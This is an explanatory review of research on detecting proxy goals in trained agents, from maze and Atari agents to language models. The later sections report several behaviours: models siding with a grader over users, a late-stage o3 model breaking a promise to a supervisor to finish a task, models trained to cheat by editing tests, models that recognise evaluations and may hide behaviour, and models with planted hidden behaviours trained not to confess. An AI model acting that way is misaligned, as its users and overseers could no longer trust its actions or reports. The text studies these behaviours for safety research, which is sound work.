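According to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), which uses the same method, the draw in step 4 favours levels with high estimated regret. It also gives some weight to levels with old estimates, which the agent's later training may have made inaccurate.

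The original version of the method also trained the agent on the newly generated levels. Jiang and colleagues found that leaving out this training improves the guarantee, even though the agent then learns from less data. Training on random levels favors a policy that does well on average, possibly at the expense of rare levels. If a share $p$ of the training comes from the high-regret store and returns lie between 0 and 1, then under their bound the worst-case regret can exceed the lowest possible by up to $2(1-p)$. With $p = 0.5$ this is 1, the largest regret possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

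Replay depends on the generator to come up with useful levels. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, point out that random generation seldom does so when there are many ways to build a level. Their method, ACCEL, adds three steps after each replay:

1. The program makes a few small random changes to the levels it has just replayed.
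2. It runs the agent in the changed levels without training it and estimates the regret.
3. It stores the changed levels with high estimates.

ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the unfamiliar mazes, while agents trained with replay alone solved fewer than 80 per cent. These experiments had no proxy goal, so the result shows a difference in skill.

ACCEL relies on regret varying smoothly, so that a small change to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. That is plausible if the cheese is already far from the corner and the change only moves a wall. It is less plausible at the boundary between levels with the cheese in the corner and levels with it elsewhere. For a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there, regret is zero while the cheese is in the corner and can jump to nearly 1 when the cheese moves one square away. Edits that leave the cheese in the corner also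 leave regret at zero, so regret can't guide the search toward the boundary.

In the main experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ACCEL made 12 edits to each level. In Cheese in the Corner, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it never moved the cheese. ACCEL could therefore turn one distinguishing level into many others with different walls, but it could not create the first such level.

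### Estimating regret

To calculate regret exactly, the program would have to know the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two estimates. The max-latest estimate is

$$\hat{G}_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta) = \hat{V}_{\max}(\theta) - \hat{V}_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\hat{V}_{\max}(\theta)$ is the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in this level during training and $\hat{V}_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of the current policy there. The oracle-latest estimate replaces the first term with the true maximum:

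$$\hat{G}_{\text{oracle-latest}}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - \hat{V}_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

When the mouse only has to reach the cheese, the maximum return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of steps in the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, the program finds the maximum by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests. The researchers included the oracle to simulate a better estimator than anyone has for complicated tasks, where no program can directly compute the best solution.

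The max-latest estimate works only if the agent has done well in the level at least once. In the 5 by 5 grid from earlier, an agent that seeks the far corner steps on cheese in a side corner on only 1 of its 70 shortest paths, so it has a 13 per cent chance of getting the cheese in ten runs. If it never does, its highest and average returns are both zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, although the true regret is close to 1. With the cheese in the centre cell, ten runs almost certainly include a success, and the estimate is close to the true value of about one half. The estimate is therefore more likely to miss the side-corner level, which gave the strongest evidence in a targeted test.

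During training, early versions of the agent move more randomly and may find the cheese by luck. An investigator who runs the search only on a finished agent doesn't have that advantage. A second agent could supply the best known return instead, but if it went through the same training, it might seek the corner too, in which case the difference between the two agents' returns would be zero.

Other scores have similar weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues also tried averaging the amounts by which actions led to more reward than the critic had predicted. They call this estimate highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy. The score stays near zero if the critic correctly predicts that the mouse will run to the corner and earn nothing.

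*PACE* (2026) also criticises the scores in prioritized level replay and ACCEL, because errors in the critic's estimates can distort them. It proposes scoring a level by how much training on it changes the policy. That may not help with a firmly learned proxy, because an agent that never reaches the cheese in a level learns little there that would change its policy.

### Where each method failed

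Domain randomization needed a surprisingly large share of distinguishing levels. The next table shows the results for the two games in which each agent trained for 200 million steps. The number of levels is calculated by assuming that each of the 256 parallel copies of the game gets one new level every 128 steps.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Expected number in training | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish |
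|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | Intended goal | Intended goal |
| 1% | 15,600 | Proxy goal | Intended goal |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | Proxy goal | Proxy goal |
| 0.001% | 16 | Proxy goal | Proxy goal |

In Keys and Chests, the threshold was again around 10 per cent. So even thousands of levels that penalised the proxy were not enough when most other levels rewarded it, although 2 per cent of levels had been enough in CoinRun.

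The regret-based methods needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, replay and ACCEL both learned the intended goal with either estimate of regret when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of those generated, and some combinations did so at lower shares. Replay with the max-latest estimate was generally the least robust of the four combinations. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. At that share, its generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels during training in the two cheese games. ACCEL could keep and vary those levels, while domain randomization used each one only once.

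When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, this version of ACCEL failed too. The theorem guarantees robustness for any training mix, but the actual adversaries included fewer distinguishing levels as those levels became rarer in the mix.

The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time as domain randomization, because they also run the agent in levels they don't train it on. This extra time does not explain their advantage. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers continued domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1 per cent, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish, but at lower shares they still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

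The researchers measured these results by running every trained agent in 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. They also checked that agents with a low score earned a high return on the proxy goal. Both are targeted tests. In Keys and Chests, they counted the average number of keys the agent carried, because more than three are useless when there are only three chests.

### Cheese in 122 positions

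An average over 256 mazes can hide failures that occur only in certain places. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also fixed one maze's walls and the mouse's starting square, and put the cheese on each of the 122 other free squares in turn. They coloured each square by the agent's average return with the cheese there.

Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or a more advanced method generally reached the cheese on a larger part of the map. But some maps still had "blind spots", positions where the agent failed. Five blind spots out of 122 positions would lower the average success rate by only about 4 percentage points.

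The maps cover one agent for each training method and mix (the first of eight seeds) and a single arrangement of walls, so a blind spot could come from an unusual training run or from walls that the mouse finds hard to get around. Repeating the map with different walls would show whether the failures stay in the same places. The agents also had only 512 steps for each cheese position, which is enough for just four full-length runs if the mouse never finds the cheese.

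The map covers every cheese position, so it can reveal failures that a random sample would miss. This is possible because only one parameter changes. There are too many arrangements of walls to test them all. The researchers also had to know that the cheese's position was the parameter to vary.

### How the search went wrong in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Its adversary did not favour the distinguishing levels, although the adversaries in the other games had. ACCEL did well in the same game when it used the oracle instead, so the poor result came from the estimate.

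Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in a level with only three chests. The program then underestimates the highest return possible there. For example, ignoring the discount, an agent that hoards keys might never have opened more than one chest in such a level before time ran out. Its highest and latest returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although the true value is 2. In a level with ten chests, the agent usually opens two and has once opened three. The estimated regret there is 1, so the adversary keeps the ten-chest level, which is the wrong one. The researchers think ACCEL's flexibility made this problem worse than it was with replay. This is probably because ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels it has wrongly chosen.

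Hoarding keys may also lower the agent's return too little to stand out. With the discount factor of 0.999 in these experiments, opening three chests 50 steps late lowers a return of nearly 3 by less than 0.15. The regret becomes large only if the agent runs out of time. Even with a perfect estimate of regret, this kind of search can overlook a proxy that lowers the return slightly in every level, because it looks for proxies that lower it a lot in some level.

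### Does the search need hypotheses?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that they do not assume prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of the distinguishing levels. This is true of the algorithms, which use only the intended reward. But someone still has to supply that reward, the space of possible levels and, for ACCEL, the edits. Each of these choices can limit what the search can find.

The reward has to be correct even in unusual levels. This is easy for a mouse that should reach the cheese wherever it is, but harder in the maze with the yellow gem and the red line. Somebody would have to decide whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things before an adversary could calculate regret there, and anyone who asks that question has already thought of the proxy. If they decided wrongly, the calculated regret would be high for an agent that did what the designers wanted. The researchers acknowledge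 that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases and leave the problem to future work.

The adversary also needs to be able to choose levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If a CoinRun generator can put the coin only at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right has little regret except in levels where it fails to pass an obstacle. Searching a million such levels would find difficult jumps but would not reveal the proxy.

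The levels may not need to cover every case, however. In one experiment, the rare distinguishing levels had cheese only in a small region around the corner. Some agents trained with the regret-based methods still learned to find it anywhere in the maze, while agents trained with domain randomization did poorly for every size of region.

ACCEL's results also depend on how it edits levels. In one version, the last of the 12 edits moved the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, chose at random which of the two objects would be scarce. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training mix contained none. In another version, edited levels were distinguishing only as often as new levels from the generator. It did worse than the main version because it could not multiply the distinguishing levels it had already found.

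An investigator can write an edit for every setting of a level generator without any idea of what the agent has learned, so an edit that moves the cheese need not come from a guess that its position matters. Similarly, an edit that changes the numbers of keys and chests would produce levels with too many keys even if nobody suspected the agent of hoarding them. This is an advantage over naming proxies one by one, but it does not help with a feature that the generator has no setting for.

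The experiment depended on named proxies much more than the algorithms did. To compare the methods against a known answer, the researchers chose the corner, the dish and the keys, wrote a separate generator for the levels that would expose each one, and scored the finished agents on those levels. The results show that a search can find levels that expose a proxy the researchers planted, but are weaker evidence that it would expose one nobody had planned.

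The labels also made the adversary's choices easy to interpret. The researchers could count the distinguishing levels in the store because they knew which levels had the cheese in the corner. Without labels, an investigator would get a list of mazes with high regret and would have to watch the runs to see whether the mouse had gone to the wrong place or got lost.

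## Language-model agents: changing cues in the task

A maze generator has a fixed list of settings, so a search program can vary all of them. Tasks for a language model consist of text, and nobody can list everything that might vary in a sentence, so the experiments below again start from a named proxy. A level is now either a question with the tools for answering it or a simulated workplace with files and a supervisor. The environment parameter is either a piece of text, such as a tag in front of the question, or a fact about the task.

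### Needless questions

In 2022, Shah and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Without training it further, they gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates sums such as $x + y - 3$. The computer asks the user for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. All ten sums had exactly two unknowns.

The researchers varied the number of unknowns from zero to three, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for what it needed. With none, it still asked a question, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value as soon as all variables were known. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was, and gave the correct answer, 8, after the user replied "6".

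The tests with one and three unknowns rule out "ask two questions, then answer", which also fits all ten examples. That leaves the rule Shah and colleagues propose, "ask at least one question before answering".

A similar habit has since appeared in a trained agent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent on tasks such as customer service, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The developers then noticed needless follow-up questions in other conversations. They added penalties for unnecessary content and for asking for clarification instead of answering, and these penalties made the questions less common.

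### A tag that triggers web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a proxy of this kind. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics questions, for which code helps. They added a cue to every factual question but to no mathematics questions.

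The experiment used three cues, each in its own training run: a source line naming a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues shows whether a question needs a search. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the others. The only reward was 1 point for a correct answer. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the question set.

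For the test, the researchers made counterfactual pairs: the same mathematics question with the cue and without it. Their measure of reliance on the cue is the difference in how often the agent searches,

$$\Delta = \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid x, a) - \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $a$ is the cue and $\hat{\pi}$ is the observed rate. For a baseline, they gave the same pairs to an agent that had trained on the same questions without any cues. DeepMath is the source of the mathematics questions used in training, and GSM8K is a set of school-level problems that the agent had not trained on.

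| Cue | Test questions | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Difference | Difference after cue-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
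| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |

The last column shows that the cues hardly made an agent search unless they had accompanied factual questions during its training.

An investigator who checked only the answers could easily have missed the needless searches. With the web-index line, the agent searched on 40 per cent of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent without the line. Looking for levels with high regret would have found little, because the needless searches did not reduce the reward.

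### Why the code cues had little effect

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding cues that suggest code to the mathematics questions in training and then testing the agents on factual questions. On questions from the same source as in training, a notebook cell header changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3 points and a "code" tag by +0.7. The line that opens a Python script raised the rate by 5.2 points, but most of that effect did not come from the training, since the same line raised the rate by 4.1 points in the agent trained without cues and by 3.4 points in the untrained model.

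The researchers' explanation is that an agent forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50.

But the code cues might also have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to check. Code cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on mathematics questions raised needless Python calls by at most 2.2 points. They conclude that competence makes the shortcut possible and that a cue whose meaning fits the tool makes it much stronger.

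"Competence" may be the wrong word for this. Before training, the model already solved 58 per cent of the DeepMath test questions but only 25 per cent of the factual ones, and training did not improve its mathematics. A simpler explanation is that searching earned the agent a lot of extra reward during training while running code earned little, so the algorithm strengthened searching and its link to the cue.

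The experiment can't settle this, because it has only one tool of each kind and one training run per condition. The effect of meaning is also less clear than it looks. The cue-free agent's searches on DeepMath questions fell by 2.2 points when the notebook header was added. Relative to that lower baseline, training with the header raised searches by 5.7 points, close to the 6.7 points for the reference tag on the same questions.

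### Two ways to weaken the shortcut

Yang and colleagues varied how reliably the answer tags predicted search questions in training. When 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the questions with the cue were search questions, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points respectively. At 70 per cent, the effect was zero. The researchers suggest that there is a threshold, but with one run per setting they can locate it only roughly. At 50 per cent, where the cue carries no information, the difference was 2.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements.

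Exceptions in 20 per cent of the questions with the cue were not enough here, although exceptions in 2 per cent of the levels had been enough in CoinRun.

The second remedy changes the reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question and each tool call and judges whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each unnecessary call costs the agent half a point:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}).$$

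With this penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3 per cent of the mathematics questions, with or without the cue, and their accuracy did not fall. An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require a list of suspected cues. However, Yang and colleagues report its results only for mathematics, where never searching is the right policy. An agent that had learned to search less on everything would do just as well on these questions. Its search rate and accuracy on factual questions would show whether this had happened.

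### Proxy goal or shortcut

The agent's behaviour is better described as a shortcut in choosing actions than as a proxy goal such as "search when the cue is there". The definition by Shah and colleagues requires an agent to pursue the proxy goal competently, which here would mean searching nearly every time it saw the cue. This agent searched in at most 40 per cent of those cases, and after searching it usually went on to solve the problem, so it was still pursuing correct answers.

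This case differs from CoinRun, where the agent ran right instead of collecting the coin. It would be closer to CoinRun if each search cost money and the designers wanted correct answers at low cost. The same behaviour would then fall short of the intended goal, but it would still be too irregular to count as competently pursuing a different goal.

Gopher's needless questions are a better candidate for a proxy goal, because "ask at least once, then answer" describes its behaviour with every number of unknowns tested. But Gopher received no reward for following that rule. It may have just continued the pattern of a prompt in which every dialogue began with a question. Shah and colleagues still count this as goal misgeneralization, because their definition covers any learning system, not only those trained with rewards.

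### Setting the grader against the user

Grader approval is a proxy that could matter in many more tasks. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training, and as long as it rewards what users want, a model that pursues its approval behaves just like one that serves the user. To tell the two apart, an investigator can ask for an even number and attach a note that the grader rewards odd ones.

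Such a note may give the test away, however. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believes about the grader before the test began. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded as follows:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards one coding style, such as building a list in a single expression, and users prefer the alternative, an explicit loop.
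2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which mentioned neither preference, and counted how often each style appeared.

Both styles produce working code, so the task itself doesn't favour either. If $R_1$ is the rate of the first style when the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ is the rate when the user prefers it, the measure is

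$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model's behaviour favours the grader. The logarithms keep rates near 0 or 100 per cent comparable with other rates.

The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences, because a model that learns only what one party prefers may infer that others prefer the same thing. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain style. It inferred that the leadership wanted that style too, and adopted it.

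Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew from the early to the late stage. Its preferences among those three changed much less. On two of the four main tests, however, the growth was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed.

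Another test involved a conflict with more at stake. In a simulated workplace, the agent could get the access it needed to finish a task only by promising a supervisor never to use the file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed this.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$, calculated from the rates |
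|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

"Satisfy the grader" is more plausibly a proxy goal than "search when the cue is there", because satisfying the grader required a different action in each task, and the late model often changed its action when its belief about the grader changed.

The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In the contest between grader and users, this training raised the difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$ from 29 to 83 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from zero to 7 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's independent impression that the first model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the second.

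The finding that this tendency grows calls for caution because it comes from a single training run. The method has also not been shown to recognise a user-serving model reliably. The researchers tested it on three models that they had trained to favour the grader, the leadership and users respectively. It identified the first two correctly in all four tests, but the model trained to favour users seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of the four. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

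The o3 models' written reasoning also mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, so part of the measured preference may reflect which documents the model recalled during the task. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the growth, including better recall at later stages, and found that none was sufficient to explain it.

### One change of wording, many effects

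Adding even a short tag to a question can affect a language model in several ways at once, whereas moving a coin leaves the rest of the level unchanged. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the tags contain no information about the answers, yet the "code" tag raised the *untrained* model's accuracy on factual questions from 25.4 to 46.0 per cent. The web-index line lowered its accuracy on another set of factual questions from 27.8 to 9.6 per cent. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test and a standard error of about 2 points, so these changes are far too large to be chance.

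Training can also have side effects. For the agent trained with answer tags, adding the tags to GSM8K problems lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent. The agent searched on only 9.5 per cent of those problems, so searching could not explain the whole drop even if every search had led to a wrong answer. The untrained model lost only 1 point when the tags were added, so the agent must have learned some response to the tags besides searching.

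Comparing with an agent trained without cues removes the effects that the wording would have had anyway. In the experiment with the promise, the two sets of documents served a similar purpose. Both made the early model break its promise much less often, probably because they contained so much about honesty. If the researchers had used only one set, they might have attributed that change to the model's belief about the grader.

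The position of text in the prompt also matters. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict directly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 sided clearly with the grader if the statement was in the developer's instructions, but only weakly on average if it was in the user's message. They then put a one-line label before the user's message to make the model think about whether it was being tested. Without the label, the model shifted towards the grader by 40 percentage points against users and 19 against the leadership. With it, the shifts were −5 and −9 points, so an investigator who tried only one version could have concluded either that the model shifted towards the grader or that it did not.

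### When the model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a mouse in a maze, can suspect that someone has changed its environment to find out what it wants. It has read about AI evaluations, and a request that spells out a conflict between a grader and a user resembles one. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 considers that the stated conflict is "maybe" a "trap". A model that pursues approval will side with the user in the test if it decides that the evaluators want it to.

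A small calculation shows how much evidence this can cost. Suppose that a model serving the user always picks the user's option, and that a model pursuing the grader's approval picks it by accident in 2 per cent of runs. One such choice then favours "serves the user" by 50 to 1. Now suppose that the second model recognises the test in 30 per cent of runs and always picks the user's option when it does. It then picks that option in

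$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.02 = 0.314$$

of all runs, and the same choice favours "serves the user" by only about 3 to 1. More runs may not help if the model recognises the scenario every time or never. The investigator would need scenarios that look different.

Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 models reasoned about being evaluated more often at the late stage than at the early one. With the document method, the models had also sided with the grader consistently more over this period, but tests that stated the conflict in the prompt did not show the same consistent growth. When the statement was in the user's message, the shift towards the grader rose from 56 to 69 percentage points in conflicts between the grader and users, but stayed about the same in conflicts between the grader and the leadership, at 50 and 48. When the statement was elsewhere in the prompt, the early model had the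 larger shift.

The researchers think the discrepancy most likely arose because the models recognised the test, but their evidence is indirect. It was rare for an o3 model to state that it had recognised a test and then choose against the grader. GPT-5.5 did this far more often, but only when the conflict was in the user's message. The late o3 model was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any statement in a prompt. Both methods had recovered most of the preferences the researchers had planted, so those checks don't show which method to trust when the two disagree. The results on Redwood's models are a better reason to favour the document method.

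A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is trying to satisfy a grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, another model labelled the transcripts and found that the o3 models wrote about satisfying a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of them, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

Changing a model's beliefs through documents removes the stated conflict from the prompt, but the model can still suspect that it is being tested. In one run of the promise experiment, the late o3 model recalled the documents, considered which evaluation it might be in, and concluded that the grader would probably just run the unit tests. It then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models might notice that the beliefs were implanted and hide the behaviour that the test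 was meant to reveal.

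## Finding proxies that nobody had listed

Most of the tests so far began with a proxy that the investigators had thought of. A search for levels with high regret can start without a suspected proxy, but it produces only a list of levels, and somebody still has to work out what the agent was pursuing in them. Investigators need another source of hypotheses to test for a proxy that nobody on the team suspects.

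Researchers sometimes discover unlisted proxies by accident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. It mostly leaves out staged tests and concentrates on behaviour that researchers noticed while working on something else.

Researchers can find a strange behaviour by accident, without suspecting it first. But people only notice what looks strange, and an agent that reaches the right place for the wrong reason looks normal until its environment changes. Many of the anecdotes also involve a badly chosen reward, so they are examples of specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

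### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles move up and down at opposite edges of the screen, and a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered an unsuspected proxy in this game because they had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It works in three stages:

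1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. A fixed set of functions turns the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. Another algorithm then copies its behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

When the researchers read the tree for Pong, they saw that the agent chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

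This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. If the ball's height varies evenly over the 156 pixels in which the paddles move, the typical error in predicting it from the opponent's height is about

$$\frac{156}{\sqrt{12}}\times\sqrt{1-0.996^2}\approx 4 \text{ pixels}.$$

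The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so it can return most balls without using the ball's position. The researchers add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

They then tested the hypothesis in two altered games. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it stops moving once it has returned the ball. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so a program makes the LazyEnemy change by editing the console's memory (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous value.

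In the ordinary game, the readable agent scored 17.2 on average and a standard deep network scored 16.4, while random play scored −20.7. When the opponent was invisible, both scored about as low as random play. Changing the opponent's behaviour also lowered the agents' scores.

LazyEnemy is the cleaner of the two tests because an invisible opponent makes the picture unfamiliar, and a network might play badly for that reason alone. In LazyEnemy every object is still visible, and an agent that follows the ball would have no trouble. An agent that follows the opponent would stay near the height where the opponent hit the ball, so it would miss most balls that came at an angle. Recording the height of the agent's paddle would show this behavior more directly than the score does.

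The hypothesis came from reading one agent, but it also held for deep networks that nobody could read. This is probably the most useful part of the result, because an investigator can train a readable agent on the same task, look for its shortcuts, and then test for those shortcuts in the agent that matters. The two agents may still learn different shortcuts, as agents with different seeds did in the colour and shape mazes.

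Maps of pixel influence, like those computed for the critic in CoinRun, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed consistent with sensible play. They showed that the opponent's paddle influenced the network, but not what the network used it for.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play NoEnemy, where the opponent is invisible. This makes it less likely that the earlier failures came from a lack of skill.

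### What a readable policy can leave out

A decision tree can contain only the objects and relations that its designers listed. If Delfosse and colleagues had left out the opponent, thinking that a player only needs to watch the ball, their agent could not have learned the shortcut. They would then have had no reason to suspect it in the deep networks either. They acknowledge that their list cannot describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so a proxy based on the maze's shape would not show up in the tree. Adding more to the list doesn't fully solve this, because irrelevant features make the tree harder to read.

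Being able to read a policy also doesn't show whether a failure comes from a proxy goal or from the reward itself. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but the agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than reaching the joey, so the agent was pursuing exactly what the game rewarded. Telling this apart from a proxy goal requires checking the scoring as well as the policy.

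Another weakness is that the tree in Pong is a copy of a network and may not behave exactly like it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* avoids this by training the decision tree directly, so the rules an investigator reads are the policy itself. In a case study on DistShift, the small grid whose target never moved during training, these rules exposed a shortcut that relied on the target's fixed position.

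In such a case, the evidence may be a question missing from the tree, whereas in Pong the tree contained the suspicious question. If none of the tree's questions depends on where the target is, the agent cannot be steering towards it, even if it reliably gets there. An investigator who reads only the questions in the tree could overlook this.

### Altering games without a hypothesis

Blüml and colleagues reversed the usual order by changing many games first and then looking for failures. Their collection, HackAtari, has 224 variations of 33 Atari games. Most make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so if an agent does worse in one of these, greater difficulty can't be the reason. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars.

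To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited about 130 people. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong with the lazy opponent. But even agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games, after subtracting a random agent's score.

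The failures also differed between agents. In the game Amidar, one variation turns the player's figure into a paint roller and another turns the enemies into pigs. The table shows typical scores for three training methods.

| Training method | Original game | Player as paint roller | Enemies as pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |

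The agents trained with PPO depended on how the player looked, while those trained with i-DQN depended on how the enemies looked. An investigator who had changed only the player's appearance, or only the enemies', would have missed the problem in one of the two groups of agents.

Blüml and colleagues go a little too far in concluding from the lower scores that the agents had learned shortcuts. The human scores rule out greater difficulty as the cause. But people recognise a pig without practice, while a network that has never seen one may not detect an enemy at all, which would be a capability failure.

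Their results for agents that receive a list of objects help separate the two explanations. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, as one would expect, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores a lot, which unfamiliar pictures can't explain.

A library of changes can therefore produce leads that nobody thought of in advance, but someone still has to identify the proxy behind each one. In Pong, the low score against a lazy opponent makes sense only because the researchers already knew what the tree contained. The library is also limited to changes that its makers thought of and could make by editing the console's memory.

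### Auditing models with a planted behaviour

Investigators can question a language model, or have another model question it. To measure how often this uncovers a hidden behaviour, they first plant one in a model, so that they know what there is to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country.

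They planted the behaviours in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour. Many models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

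The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it had to name ten possible behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
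| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the *user's* next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |

The idea of having the target write the user's message comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). A model that has learned to hide something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

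The three successful techniques made no difference when the investigator had to use them on its own, and success rates were 34.5 to 35.0 per cent. They helped only when a second model wrote many different prompts, ran them all and returned the answers, apparently because the investigator did not try enough different things on its own.

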